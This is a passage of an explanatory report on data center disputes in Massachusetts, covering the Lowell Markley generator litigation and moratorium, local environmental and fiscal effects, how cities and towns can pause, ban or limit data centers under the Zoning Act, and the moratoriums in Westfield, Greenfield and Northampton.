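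Eight residents appealed to MassDEP, arguing, among other things, that the state should have studied the combined effect of old and new pollution and considered alternatives to diesel. In December 2025, the hearing officer recommended rejecting the appeal, mostly on procedural grounds. Seven residents had not filed sworn statements of their own. Fortes had filed one, but he had raised only three of the eight claims during the public comment period, and the officer found that he couldn't win on those either.

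In January 2026, while waiting for a final decision, the residents noticed construction at the site. Markley's lawyer then told them that the company and MassDEP had signed a consent order in September 2025 letting Markley install and run the eight generators during the appeal. The residents say this unlawfully bypassed the appeal, since the order cites no violation for MassDEP to correct. In MassDEP's *Final Decision* (2026), issued on 27 March, Commissioner Bonnie Heiple upheld the permit and defended the order as a temporary use of the department's enforcement powers that had not affected the appeal.

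The residents sued MassDEP and Markley in Superior Court a month later. They asked the court to stop all eight generators while the case went on, according to Conservation Law Foundation's *Judge Hears Arguments in Challenge to Lowell Data Center Expansion* (2026). On 10 July, Heiple denied their remaining request to the department in MassDEP's *Final Decision on Reconsideration* (2026).

On 10 August, Judge C. William Barrett granted half of the opponents' request, blocking the four generators that Markley had not yet installed but letting it run the four it had. He found that the opponents might win because they had not had a full chance to be heard, according to Law360's *Mass. Data Center's Expansion Paused For Now*. InsideLowell's *Court Rules Against Markley and DEP on Backup Generators* quotes his view that the possible harms to residents "far outweigh any harm to Markley," which did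 not use all the generators it already had.

The order is temporary. Barrett did not decide that the exhaust had made anyone ill or that the permit was invalid. Jeff Markley said in GBH's *Court orders pause Lowell data center expansion* (2026) that the judge had seen only "a limited set of facts and arguments" and that the company would eventually win. The main case was still pending when the Conservation Law Foundation published its statement on the ruling, *Court Orders Markley to Pause Lowell Data Center Expansion* (2026). In October, AFP's reporter interviewed Castle over the noise of construction next door.

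### Lowell's moratorium

Lowell's City Council adopted its moratorium 10–0 on 10 March 2026, though some accounts give a February date. One councilor abstained because he is treasurer of a youth football league that receives money from Markley, according to *Lowell Politics* (2026), a local newsletter. The Planning Board had recommended a pause to give the city time to study energy, water, noise, emissions and other effects, and to write standards.

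Lowell's moratorium stops new data centers and expansions of existing ones for 360 days, until about 5 March 2027. The council can extend it once, by up to 180 days, with a two-thirds vote. News reports called it the first in the state, but *Massachusetts Moratoria* lists one that the town of Shutesbury adopted on 30 September 2025, so Lowell was probably only the first city to adopt one.

The moratorium had a limited effect on Markley because the company sued and the city agreed to let it go ahead with expansion plans that predated the vote. The four generators are on hold because of the residents' case against the state permit, not the moratorium. A moratorium matters more in a community with no data center because it takes effect before one is built.

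### Water and heat

Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water. Evaporating roughly 400 gallons removes the heat from one megawatt-hour of electricity. A 20 MW site that used this method for all its cooling at full power would evaporate about 190,000 gallons a day, about what 3,000 people use at home, at 65 gallons each.

That would equal the water that about 8% of Holyoke's residents use at home. Actual use could be far lower. New England's air is cold enough to do a lot of the cooling for much of the year, and closed systems reuse their water, though they often need more electricity. The strain on water supplies would be greatest in a hot, dry summer, when cooling towers need the most water and rivers and reservoirs run low.

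In Lowell, neighbors worry more about mist from the cooling towers than about shortages. Warm water in a cooling tower can harbor the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people catch by breathing in droplets. Castle stopped letting her grandchildren swim in her pool. Markley says it tests its water for the bacteria twice a year. The residents say the permit does not protect them from this risk, and they want more than the company's assurance.

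Data centers can also raise concerns about water quality. Amazon paid $20.5 million to settle a suit over nitrate in an Oregon county's only source of drinking water, according to Business Law Today's *Emerging Data Center Litigation*. The settlement doesn't prove that Amazon caused the contamination, and local conditions differ. Still, when a site is above an aquifer, as Servistar's is in Westfield, it is worth examining closely where the wastewater would go.

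Heat is probably a smaller problem, at least for a site like Holyoke's. A 20 MW data center gives off about as much heat as 30 acres of Massachusetts receive from the sun, averaged over the year. It could warm the nearest streets a little, but wind would spread most of the heat. A 900 MW data center would give off about as much heat as two square miles receive. Extra warmth would matter most in places like Markley's neighborhood, which is in the state's 93rd percentile for extreme heat days.

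### Land, jobs and tax revenue

Data centers can use land in very different ways. Markley reused a factory in Lowell, while Servistar would build on a mostly forested site in Westfield. Derek Santos, who runs New Bedford's economic development council, told The New Bedford Light that even a 95-acre site there was only a third of the size a modern data center needs. Markley's site is 14 acres, which suggests that his claim is true only of the biggest data centers.

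A project that reuses old buildings can still expand beyond its original site. The residents allege that Markley has bought homes around the site since 2019 through several companies and now owns every property but one on an adjoining street. In December 2025, a company owned by Markley's chief executive bought a closed 85 MW power plant a third of a mile away. Castle said the data center had made her property value plummet. Joe Balas, who runs a nearby office furniture company, told planners that Markley had helped raise property values by cleaning up the area, but neither he nor Castle offered sales figures.

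Data centers employ few people for their size. Markley has about 100 workers in Lowell, while the pasta plant that preceded it had more than 400 when it closed in 1997. In Af-Am Point of View's *Data Centers and Environmental Justice in Massachusetts* (2026), Jessica Mahon-Scoles, a law professor at Western New England University, says a data center employs from 30 to a few hundred workers.

Few of Markley's jobs went to people in Lowell. In return for its tax break, the company promised to hire at least 25% of its workforce locally, according to the residents' complaint. In an April 2025 filing, Markley reported seven employees who lived in Lowell, about 7% of the total. The promise may have covered people from nearby towns, so this doesn't prove that Markley broke it. Construction provides more work, and at Markley it has returned with each expansion.

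Lowell gave Markley tax relief worth an estimated $77 million over 20 years. CommonWealth Beacon reported that the company should still pay about $12 million in net taxes over that period, or $600,000 a year, roughly $5 per resident. Without the deal, the city might not have collected the $77 million, because the site had produced little for two decades and Markley might have gone elsewhere. Still, the small revenue that remains shows how much a tax agreement can give away.

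Servistar's campus would be bigger than Markley's, and its average yearly payment to Westfield would be nearly 15 times as large. Supporters also point to Virginia, where data centers allowed residential property tax cuts. Virginia's local governments collect much of their data center revenue by taxing the computers, which Westfield agreed not to do. A Massachusetts city can't expect similar revenue if it exempts the most valuable equipment.

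### The arguments for and against hosting

Union electricians spoke in favor of data centers at Lowell's hearing, wearing "Stand with Markley" shirts and describing how work at the site had advanced their careers. Charlie Desourdy, Markley's chief information officer, warned that a pause might slow hiring. Councilor Rita Mercier called the site "magnificent" and said she was torn between the union and the neighbors, then voted for the moratorium. Supporters of the moratorium could reply that a one-year pause on expansion threatened none of the site's permanent jobs, but that would do little to reassure electricians who make their living from expansions.

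Officials who support data centers mostly cite investment. Representative Michael Finn, who pushed for the state tax exemption with Westfield in mind, said the campus would become the city's largest taxpayer on the day it opened. He thought $1 billion of investment in a small community was worth the effort. This is a serious argument in western Massachusetts, where large investments are rare. But a city can sign a bad deal, and the money may never arrive, as it still hasn't in Westfield.

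Aaron Vega, president of the Western Massachusetts Economic Development Council, told CommonWealth Beacon that people will accept paying a few pennies more for green energy but will react very differently if they think a data center has raised their energy bills. BusinessWest wanted the jobs and tax revenue but supported moratoriums so that communities could understand the risks first.

Markley argues that people already depend on its services. It says it serves more than 600 clients in Massachusetts, including schools and medical providers, and that its opponents are a small, vocal minority. Both claims may be true, but they don't settle the dispute, because the noise and fumes fall on the people next door rather than on the clients who benefit. Better equipment or a different site might preserve most of the benefits with less harm to neighbors.

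Governor Healey connects data centers to her goal of making Massachusetts a leader in applied AI, the use of AI in fields such as medicine. A 2024 law set aside $100 million for a Massachusetts AI Hub, and in early 2026 she said, "We need data centers." The state could pursue much of this plan without hosting large data centers, because a hospital in Springfield can use an AI model running in Virginia, but some customers need the faster connections that nearby ones offer. By September, Healey was promising that the state would refuse any data center that its host community had not accepted.

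Opponents stress that a mistake would be hard to undo. "You're stuck living with it," said Stephanie McColaugh, a planning board member in Everett, near Boston, who proposed a citywide ban. Michael Cantalupa, a developer there, replied that new technology might solve many of the environmental problems and that a ban would tell other companies the city was "closed for business." McColaugh said she would be open to a data center if there were evidence that it could avoid environmental damage and if its owners paid for the infrastructure.

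Environmental justice groups add that the same neighborhoods keep getting the pollution. In *Massachusetts must put communities before data center profits*, Mendes and Bejjani (2026) argue that working-class neighborhoods and communities of color too often bear this burden. About 65% of the people in the census tract around Markley belong to minority groups. *Lowell Politics* points out that a textile bleachery opened on the site in 1833, before any houses, and that developers built homes around it for the workers. That history helps explain the location, but it doesn't settle how much more pollution the state should allow there now.

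Mahon-Scoles wants statewide rules. She warns that if each community decides for itself, those with the time and money to resist will keep data centers out, and developers will go to places that lack the resources to deal with the harm. Holyoke, one of the poorest cities in Massachusetts, is a partial counterexample, because its residents organized and won a ban within weeks. Lowell's residents had help from Yale's law clinic and two other legal teams but won only a temporary order against half of the new generators.

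## What can a Massachusetts city or town legally do to stop or limit a data center?

A Massachusetts city or town can pause data centers for about a year with little legal risk, as long as it uses the time to plan. It can also confine them to certain districts or require a special permit for each one. It can probably ban them permanently, although apparently no appellate court in the state had ruled on such a ban by December 2026.

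This power comes from the Zoning Act, chapter 40A of the state's General Laws. A community's zoning code divides its land into districts and lists what owners may do in each. Some uses require a special permit. If the code instead allows a use "by right," officials must approve any project that meets the written standards.

Many zoning codes don't mention data centers. The City of Greenfield's *Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives this gap as a reason for the city's pause. Shutesbury's code prohibits any use it doesn't list, so data centers were arguably illegal there before the town acted. But without an explicit rule, a data center might have counted as "light industry," according to the Shutesbury Planning Board's *Planning Board Report to Shutesbury Town Meeting* (2025).

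### Passing a zoning rule

A moratorium, a ban and a size limit all go through the same steps, which the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 5* sets out:

1. Someone submits a proposal to the city council or the town's selectboard. Local boards, owners of affected land and groups of voters can all do this. In a city, ten registered voters are enough.
2. The council or selectboard sends the proposal to the planning board within 14 days.
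3. The planning board holds a public hearing within 65 days. Notice must run in a newspaper in two successive weeks, starting at least 14 days before the hearing. In a city, the council or one of its committees must hold a hearing too, either jointly with the planning board or separately.
4. The planning board reports its recommendation. If it hasn't done so 21 days after the hearing, the council or town meeting can vote without it.
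5. The council or town meeting adopts, amends or rejects the proposal. Adoption takes a two-thirds vote.

In a city, that means two-thirds of all the councilors, including any who are absent or abstain. Lowell has 11, so its moratorium needed eight votes and got ten. In a town, it means two-thirds of the votes cast at town meeting. Shutesbury's data center article passed 48 to 16, according to minutes from the Town of Shutesbury (2025). It needed 43 votes. The Legislature has lowered the threshold to a simple majority for some housing measures, but not for data center rules.

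Repealing a zoning rule also takes a two-thirds vote. If Holyoke's council wants to replace its ban with a size limit, a little over a third of its members can block the change. A moratorium is easier to undo because it expires by itself.

If a city council or town meeting rejects a proposal, it can't consider the same proposal again for two years unless the planning board recommends adopting it. Supporters of a ban who aren't sure they have enough votes therefore have a reason to start with a moratorium.

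A council has 90 days after its hearing to vote, and a town meeting has six months after the planning board's hearing. If either misses its deadline, it needs another hearing before it can vote. *Amherst officials delay decisions on data center ban or moratorium until 2027* (Merzbach, 2026) reports that the Planning Board and a Town Council committee opened a joint hearing in November and continued it to 6 January.

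### The attorney general's review

Towns must send their new bylaws to the state attorney general for approval. Cities only have to send a copy of a new zoning ordinance after they adopt it. Holyoke's ban and the moratoriums in Northampton, Easthampton, Greenfield and Westfield therefore did not need state approval.

The attorney general has 90 days to decide and can take longer. The office took another 90 days to review two articles that voters in Dudley, in central Massachusetts, passed in October 2024, The Yankee Express (2025) reported. That moved the deadline to late April 2025, six months after the vote.

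A zoning bylaw can take effect before this review ends. Once the town completes the required publication, the bylaw is treated as having been in effect since the town meeting vote. If the attorney general disapproves it, the old zoning is treated as having stayed in effect throughout. These rules apply to Athol's moratorium, which voters passed on 30 November and which the attorney general has until at least the end of February 2027 to approve or disapprove.

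The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office checks whether bylaws conflict with the constitution or state law. It does not judge whether they are good policy. In a decision on bylaws from the town of Carver, the office described its authority as a "limited power of disapproval" and said that it presumes a bylaw is valid.

In February 2026 the office approved a Southborough bylaw that let Costco apply to build a store. It rejected a resident's complaint of spot zoning, which means singling out one property for special treatment, according to *AG greenlights zoning bylaw passed for Costco* (2026) on the local news site MySouthborough. A landowner might make the same complaint about a data center rule that a town wrote with one site in mind. Rules that cover the whole town, as most of these do, largely avoid the problem.

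A town also has to use the right kind of bylaw. Wendell, a small town in Franklin County, tried to license battery storage through a general bylaw, the kind towns use for matters other than zoning. General bylaws usually need only a simple majority and no planning board hearing. The attorney general disapproved Wendell's bylaw because it regulated land use and so had to follow the Zoning Act's procedure.

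Wendell sued and lost in the Massachusetts Land Court (*Memorandum of Decision on Cross Motions for Judgment on the Pleadings*, 2026). The Greenfield Recorder (2026) reported that the court agreed the town should have passed the measure, "if at all, as a zoning bylaw." A town that lacks a two-thirds majority for a data center ban therefore can't avoid that requirement by calling the ban something other than a zoning bylaw.

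The attorney general has approved at least two data center bylaws. The first was Shutesbury's, approved in January 2026, according to a notice from the town. It combined a moratorium with a prohibition in all four of the town's zoning districts, and the attorney general approved both parts. This is why some reports call it a pause and others a ban. The planning board's chair, Nathan Murphy, cast the board's only vote against the bylaw. He saw no need to temporarily halt something the town already prohibited.

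### When a moratorium is lawful

The Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, has decided three important cases about slowing or pausing development. All of them involved housing.

In *Collura v. Arlington* (1975), the court upheld a two-year halt on new apartment buildings in parts of Arlington. The town was working on a comprehensive plan, and without the halt developers could have put up buildings that the finished plan would have ruled out. The landowner hadn't raised a constitutional claim, so the court considered only whether state law allowed the halt.

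The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court considered the constitutional question in *Sturges v. Chilmark* (1980). Chilmark, a town of about 400 people on Martha's Vineyard, worried that its soil couldn't handle the sewage from many new houses and that its water supply would suffer. It limited building on newly subdivided land to a tenth of the lots each year for ten years. A Land Court judge struck down the limit because the town hadn't brought expert testimony about the soil.

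The high court reversed that ruling. Because Chilmark wanted time to find out whether it had a problem, it didn't have to prove the problem first, only show a reasonable basis for its worry. It had done so with "specific, tangible concerns" drawn from government studies. The landowners then had the heavy burden of showing that the limit had no rational connection to a legitimate public purpose, and they failed.

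Hadley, which lies between Northampton and Amherst, went beyond what the law allows. In 1988 the town limited how many houses an owner of several lots could build each year. Martha Zuckerman owned 66 acres with room for about 40 houses, and the bylaw would have let her build four a year for ten years. The town intended the limit to be permanent. After 15 years it still hadn't written the comprehensive land use plan or made many of the other changes its own studies had recommended.

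In *Martha W. Zuckerman vs. Town of Hadley* (2004), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court struck down a town bylaw that restricted the rate of growth. The court held that a town may give itself "breathing room" to plan for growth but may not turn it into a "choke hold." Such a restriction must either have a time limit or be clearly temporary because it serves a particular planning process.

A moratorium therefore needs a planning purpose and a limited duration. The one-year pauses on data centers easily meet the duration requirement. Even Lowell's, if the council extended it, would last 540 days, less than the two years the court allowed in Arlington.

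They should meet the first too, because noise, diesel exhaust and heavy water use are at least as tangible as Chilmark's worries about its soil. Greenfield's ordinance mentions energy, water, noise and emissions, but its stated purpose is only to let the city "consider reviewing" its zoning code, which is a weak commitment. Northampton's council voted to form a study committee the month before it adopted its pause, as Cammalleri reported, so the city has evidence of actual planning.

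Officials' public statements may also matter if someone sues. In Lowell, councilor Kim Scott said the goal "wasn't to stop development" but to protect residents and treat everyone fairly, WBUR (2026) reported. If a councilor instead called a moratorium a way to keep data centers out forever, a developer's lawyer could quote that in court. The quote might not decide the case, because courts will accept any legitimate purpose the community could plausibly have had.

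The legal risk grows if a community keeps renewing its moratorium without writing any rules. The court has accepted a two-year moratorium and rejected an open-ended limit that had lasted 15 years. Whether a length in between is legal depends on how much time the community reasonably needs for planning.

### Whether a permanent ban is lawful

The Hadley decision does not seem to rule out a data center ban, even though a ban has no end date. The court distinguished limits on when owners may use their land from limits on how they may use it. Hadley allowed houses but limited how quickly owners could build them. A data center ban limits how people use land, like a rule that keeps factories out of a residential district, and such rules are normally permanent. The court also said that Hadley could adopt any combination of lawful zoning rules to preserve its character, including ones that limited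 growth in practice.

A ban still needs a rational connection to public health, safety or welfare. Courts uphold a zoning rule if its reasonableness is "fairly debatable," and people do disagree about data centers. Noise and pollution would be a safer basis for a ban than the cost of town services, because the court didn't accept fiscal pressure as a reason for Hadley's permanent limit.

A developer could still cite the Hadley court's objection that the town was pushing growth onto its neighbors, since a city that bans data centers arguably does the same. This argument seems weaker for data centers than for houses, because the court was protecting people who wanted to move to Hadley, whereas most computing can happen in another state. It would be stronger if so many communities banned data centers that developers had nowhere to build in Massachusetts.

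Holyoke's ban covers only AI data centers. A developer could call that distinction arbitrary, since a 20 MW building makes much the same noise and heat whether its servers train AI models or store bank records. The city could reply that AI facilities tend to be larger and use more power, which is probably enough under such a lenient test, but a limit based on megawatts or noise would be easier to defend.

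An owner might also claim that a ban takes property without compensation. Zuckerman made this claim as an alternative argument, and the court didn't need to decide it. The claim would be hard to win against a data center ban, since the owner could usually still put a warehouse or factory on the land.

Companies elsewhere have argued that rules aimed only at data centers are discriminatory, according to the AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use*. In Saline, Michigan, a township board refused in September 2025 to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data center, and the developer immediately sued for exclusionary zoning. The settlement allowed the project on 250 acres, with $14 million for farmland preservation, fire services and other community needs. Because defending a lawsuit is expensive, a small community can lose control of a project this way even if its legal position is good.

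The case is a poor guide to Massachusetts law, though, because a Michigan statute prohibits completely excluding a land use for which there is a demonstrated need. The Massachusetts Zoning Act instead protects particular uses, and data centers aren't among them.

The attorney general's approval of Shutesbury's prohibition is the best evidence so far that a ban is lawful, but that review is limited and a court can reach a different conclusion. Shutesbury is also a rural town where a large data center was never likely. A judge might scrutinize a ban more closely in an industrial city like Holyoke, where a developer had a site and a plan.

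### Why towns can pause data centers but not batteries

Section 3 of the Zoning Act limits local control over certain uses. Murphy told Shutesbury's voters that these include religious, educational, agricultural and solar projects, but that data centers have no such protection. A community can't "prohibit or unreasonably regulate" solar installations, or structures that help collect solar energy, except where necessary to protect public health, safety or welfare.

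The attorney general interprets this to include large batteries that store electricity for the grid, even when they stand alone. JD Supra reported that in March 2023 the office disapproved a Wendell zoning rule that prohibited stand-alone battery storage. Many western towns have since learned that they can't use a moratorium to avoid this limit.

Northfield tried to impose a moratorium on battery storage in 2024, saying in its bylaw that it needed time to study the effects and amend its zoning (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2024). The attorney general disapproved the moratorium, even though essentially the same argument worked for Chilmark. The Chilmark decision itself says that local zoning power is subject to the limits in section 3. A town's need for time to plan can justify delaying an ordinary project, but the town has to justify the restriction itself when it applies to a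 project protected by section 3.

In March 2026 the attorney general's office rejected Blandford's moratorium on large solar installations and batteries. The law firm Rich May's *Solar Zoning After Tracer Lane II* explains that the attorney general relied heavily on *Tracer Lane II*, a Supreme Judicial Court decision about solar access, and that the municipality bears the burden of justifying such restrictions. In June the office rejected three solar moratoriums from Worthington because they were too vague about their length and scope. "We took a shot, but the state is just making this impossible," Charley Rose, the chair of Worthington's Select Board, told the Daily Hampshire Gazette.

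Some towns have put batteries and data centers in the same moratorium. Gill's town meeting passed a one-year pause on both, the Greenfield Recorder reported, and Heath's planning board proposed one too. The battery part has the same weakness as Northfield's. The attorney general can disapprove part of a bylaw and approve the rest, so the data center part could still take effect, but a town would be safer voting on the two separately.

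The second data center bylaw that the attorney general approved came from Southborough, where voters decided in April 2026 to allow data centers by special permit. They also required a 1,000-foot setback from the lot line for both data centers and clean energy projects on land that borders residential or conservation districts. The state recommends 10 to 75 feet for clean energy. In August the attorney general's office approved the bylaw but warned that courts might find the setback unreasonable for solar and battery projects, according to MySouthborough's *AG's approval of recent Town zoning changes came with cautions*. For data centers, the office's only specific concern was a requirement that applicants hold two neighborhood meetings.

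The town can require those meetings, the office said, but can't refuse to accept an application because they haven't happened yet. State law gives a special permit board 65 days from the application to hold a hearing and another 90 days to decide, unless the applicant agrees to more time. If the board misses the deadline to decide, the applicant gets the permit automatically, which is a real risk for a volunteer board reviewing a complicated proposal.

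Parts of a data center project might be protected from local zoning even though the data center isn't. A community that bans data centers probably still can't ban a solar array or battery next to one. A university computing center, like the one in Holyoke, might claim protection as an educational use. State regulators can also exempt utility projects from local zoning. A battery developer asked for an exemption from the zoning of Oakham in central Massachusetts, according to the Massachusetts Energy Facilities Siting Board's *Tentative Decision* (2026). A utility might get an exemption for a substation that serves a data center, but the data center would still need local approval.

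### Projects that escape a new rule

Section 6 of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Chapter 40A* exempts some existing buildings, uses and permits, and certain plans for dividing land, from new zoning rules. An existing data center can keep running after a ban, but its owner may not be allowed to expand it.

A new rule doesn't apply to a building permit or special permit issued before the first newspaper notice of the public hearing on that rule, if the developer starts work within 12 months and keeps going at a reasonable pace. Applying for a permit before the notice isn't enough to qualify for this exemption.

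If a developer submits a subdivision plan and notifies the city or town clerk in writing before the vote that adopts a new zoning rule, the old zoning continues to govern the land. This freeze lasts while the planning board considers the plan and for eight years after approval. A preliminary plan also works if the developer submits a full one within seven months. A plan that doesn't need subdivision approval, because every lot already has access to a road, gives a three-year freeze that protects the use of the land but not details such as setbacks.

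Suppose a town that allows data centers by right in its industrial district decides to ban them. The first notice appears on 1 February 2027, the planning board holds its hearing on 22 February, and town meeting passes the ban on 3 May.

| What the developer does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Gets a building permit on 29 January | No, if work starts within 12 months and continues |
| Applies on 29 January and gets the permit on 26 February | Yes, because the permit came after the first notice |
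| Submits a subdivision plan on 20 April and notifies the clerk | No, for eight years after the plan is approved |
| Submits a plan that needs no subdivision approval on 20 April and notifies the clerk | No, for three years after the planning board endorses it |
| Submits either kind of plan on 4 May | Yes |

The developer has three months after the first notice to freeze the old zoning by filing a plan, and drawing up a plan costs very little compared with building a data center. A city or town that expects a proposal should therefore keep the time between the notice and the vote as short as possible. This is easier for a city council than for a town, which has to call a town meeting.

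In Amherst, notice of the November hearing should have appeared by the end of October, so a developer who got a permit there in December would probably have to obey a ban or moratorium that the council adopted in 2027.

A freeze preserves the old rules. If the old code required a special permit, the developer still needs one. If it prohibited every use it didn't list, as Shutesbury's did, the freeze may not help the developer.

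### Challenges in court

Markley's suit over Lowell's moratorium led to an agreement with the city, not a ruling on whether a community can pause data centers.

Even if Servistar wins its Land Court appeal and keeps its 2021 special permit, Westfield's moratorium may still apply to its project. Servistar didn't start building within 12 months of getting the permit, so Westfield could argue that the permit no longer protects the project from later zoning changes. Servistar might reply that the statewide permit extension preserved that protection.

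Law360's *AI Land Use Fights Are Just Getting Started In Mass* predicts that more of these disputes will reach the courts and the Legislature in the coming years. Holyoke's ban could face a challenge long after its adoption. Anyone who objects to how a zoning rule was adopted has to sue quickly, within 90 days in Southborough's case, but a constitutional challenge can come years later. Zuckerman sued in 2000 over a 1988 bylaw and won. An owner of affected land in Holyoke could similarly ask the Land Court to rule on the ban without first applying for a permit.

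## Which western Massachusetts communities have paused data centers, and on what terms?

By early December 2026, at least seven communities in western Massachusetts had paused new data centers: Westfield, Agawam, Greenfield, Easthampton, Northampton, Gill and Athol. Southwick apparently had too. Most of the pauses last a year and will end in the second half of 2027. When a pause ends, the old zoning applies again unless the community has replaced it.

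Of these communities, only Westfield already had a large project proposed, and city officials said the moratorium did not apply to it. The others seem to have acted as a precaution.

| Community | Status in early December 2026 | Length | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westfield | In force since early July | 365 days | Early July 2027 |
| Agawam | Adopted by early September | 270 days | Early June 2027 at the latest |
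| Greenfield | In force since 16 September | 365 days, plus up to 180 more | 16 September 2027, or 14 March 2028 if extended |
| Easthampton | Adopted between mid-September and early November | Temporary, probably a year | Probably autumn 2027 |
| Northampton | In force since 5 November | One year; the draft allowed 180 days more | 5 November 2027, or early May 2028 if extended |
| Athol | Adopted 30 November, subject to the attorney general's review | One year | About 30 November 2027 |
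| Gill | Adopted by town meeting, subject to the same review | One year | A year after the vote |
| Southwick | Adopted by early July, according to a resident | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amherst | Hearing on a ban or a moratorium resumes 6 January 2027 | Undecided | – |
| Northfield | Planning board held a hearing on a draft in October | Undecided | – |
| Heath | Planning board has proposed a pause | Undecided | – |

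### Westfield

Westfield's council voted unanimously on 18 June and again on 6 July to stop new data centers for 365 days, and the mayor reportedly signed the moratorium the next day. About a hundred people attended the June hearing, and the vast majority raised their hands in support, according to The Reminder's *Westfield council supports moratorium to halt new data centers* (2026).

Councilor Kristen Mello, who presented the measure, wants to use the year to find out where in Westfield a data center could go without harming people's health, drinking water or air. She told the Planning Board that the mountains around the city trap polluted air. Its residents already have a higher asthma rate than the state average and more exposure to PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals that contaminated the local water. Mello's Natural Resources Committee will do the research and is supposed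 to turn it into a permanent zoning ordinance.

Mello said the Board of Health could extend the moratorium if it found a public health reason to. She also said the council and the Planning Board "are not allowed to ban anything" and that only the Board of Health could. That seems to be wrong, since Holyoke's council banned AI data centers through its zoning the same week. Boards of health have their own powers under state law, so a ban in Westfield could perhaps come from either the council or the Board of Health. But if councilors believe they can't prohibit data centers, they may consider only where to put them.

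Paul Corey, one of Servistar's owners, asked at the June hearing whether the moratorium covered his company's campus. The council president cut him off, but Mello replied that zoning can't apply retroactively. The city planner, Jay Vinskey, told The Reminder that the moratorium would not affect Servistar's approval "as long as the permit is valid," and that the permit would lapse on 19 October.

A few days before that date, the Planning Board refused to extend the permit. By Vinskey's test, the campus therefore lost its protection from the moratorium on 19 October, but would regain it if the Land Court restored Servistar's permit. Vinskey also said the permit covered phase 1. Later phases of the ten-building campus would presumably need their own permits, which Servistar can't get while the moratorium lasts.

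A year's delay may not matter much to Servistar, because its campus is years away from having electricity. The city's utility would first have to complete a grid study and then build a substation at the company's expense. The utility's general manager, Tom Flaherty, estimated that the whole process would take about five years, according to The Shoestring's *Ban! Ban! Ban!* (2026). On the day of the council's first vote, federal regulators ordered the country's regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting very large customers. That order might eventually shorten the wait.

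Not everyone in Westfield wanted a pause. Jeremy Dunn, the business manager of a local electricians' union, told The Shoestring that a data center would inject money into the local economy. Ray Frappier, a resident, asked whether people on the north side were again blocking a project in their backyard, and when they would start compensating people on the south side for the lost tax revenue. State Senator John Velis, who had co-sponsored the tax exemption, said he was skeptical of moratoriums.

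Westfield already had a moratorium on battery storage, so an application for a data center could not have included large batteries. Without them, a data center would likely rely even more on diesel generators for backup power. City ordinances don't need the attorney general's approval, so the battery moratorium stands unless someone challenges it in court.

The battery moratorium also gives some idea of how the data center study may go. Councilor Karen Fanion said the moratorium was simply meant to stop applications while the council wrote an ordinance. In June her committee was still gathering information for that ordinance, and the data center study involves harder questions.

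### Greenfield

Greenfield's moratorium began with the pending sale of hydroelectric plants. Hull Street Energy, a private equity firm in Maryland, was about to buy FirstLight, which owns the Turners Falls dam and the Northfield Mountain pumped-storage plant. The Greenfield Recorder (2026) reported that Hull Street was also buying power plants in Illinois and Ohio and planned to direct their energy to data centers. Hull Street's spokesperson did not directly answer whether the firm would do the same with the local plants.

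Councilor Sarah Bolduc told the Economic Development Committee on 9 June that the city should act before a data center came to the neighborhood. But the sale doesn't obviously make Greenfield a more likely site. A power plant can sell to a customer anywhere on the regional grid, and a developer who wanted to build beside the dam or Northfield Mountain would be building in a nearby town such as Montague, Gill or Northfield, where Greenfield's rules don't apply. Gill's pause and Northfield's draft may therefore matter more than Greenfield's rules if Hull Street does have such plans.

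Bolduc offered the committee a choice between a one-year moratorium and a special permit process with rules on lighting, size and backup power. She didn't think the state would let Greenfield ban data centers outright. The committee preferred the moratorium. Councilor Rachel Gordon said she wanted it to be "as hard as humanly possible" to build a data center in the city, a remark a developer could cite in a lawsuit.

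In early July, Greenfield's Planning Board asked the City Council to pass the moratorium as an ordinary ordinance, which would need only a public hearing. Board members did not want to amend the zoning code once for the moratorium and again for the permanent rules (Schofield, 2026, *Greenfield data center moratorium to continue as proposed ordinance*). The city's draft ordinance, which the local newspaper posted online in September, amends the zoning code anyway. This was safer, since Wendell lost in court after it tried to regulate land use outside its zoning. The council adopted the moratorium unanimously on 16 September (Schofield, 2026, *Greenfield City Council adopts one-year moratorium on data centers*).

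Under the posted text, the city can't accept applications for new data centers for 365 days. The moratorium ends early if the council adopts zoning rules for data centers, and the council can extend it once, by up to 180 days, with a two-thirds vote. The ordinance "encouraged" the planning department to do research and propose changes "if any," so neither is required in the first year. If the department proposes nothing and the council extends the moratorium, the council must then write its own rules.

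The posted text also appears to ban data centers. It adds them to the zoning code's table of uses with an "N" for "no" in all 11 zoning districts, with no end date. If the council adopted the table in this form, data centers would remain illegal in Greenfield after the moratorium expired, and legalizing them would take a two-thirds vote. Shutesbury similarly combined a pause with a prohibition.

A developer could argue that the table was meant to expire with the moratorium, because the ordinance is labeled temporary. The city could reply that a zoning table stays in force until someone changes it. The council could avoid this dispute by deciding, before September 2027, whether the table expires with the moratorium.

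Norman described the measure as a moratorium on "large" data centers, but the posted text has no minimum size. A building counts as a data center if either of these is true:

- Computing equipment, together with the cooling and electrical equipment that serves it, takes up more than 25% of the floor area.
- The Building Inspector decides that the building's main purpose is to house and run servers.

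The definition covers small local data centers and even networks of computers spread across several homes. A developer can't avoid it by building in stages.

Councilor John Garrett warned in June that a broad definition might cover game developers or online shops with a few servers of their own. The posted text doesn't seem to solve this problem. An online retailer with a 300-square-foot server room in a proposed 1,000-square-foot office would use 30% of its floor area for servers, and the city would have to reject it. A hospital or factory with the same server room would be far below the limit.

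### Northampton

Some Northampton residents feared that an AI data center would replace the Coca-Cola plant on Industrial Drive, which was about to close (Cammalleri, 2026, *As Coca-Cola plant closes, Northampton weighs rules for AI data centers*). Their concern was reasonable because Markley had moved into a pasta factory in Lowell and the Holyoke developer had chosen a former paper company's complex. A bottling plant also presumably has the water supply and industrial power connection that a data center needs.

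Councilor Laurie Loisel responded on 20 August by proposing a committee to study whether the city should allow data centers and how to regulate them. Two weeks later she, Council President Rachel Maiore and Councilor Gwen Nabad sponsored a 365-day moratorium that could be extended by 180 days. Loisel hoped the pause would "take the heat off" and let the council look at the evidence calmly, according to The Reminder's *Northampton City Council considers data center moratorium* (2026).

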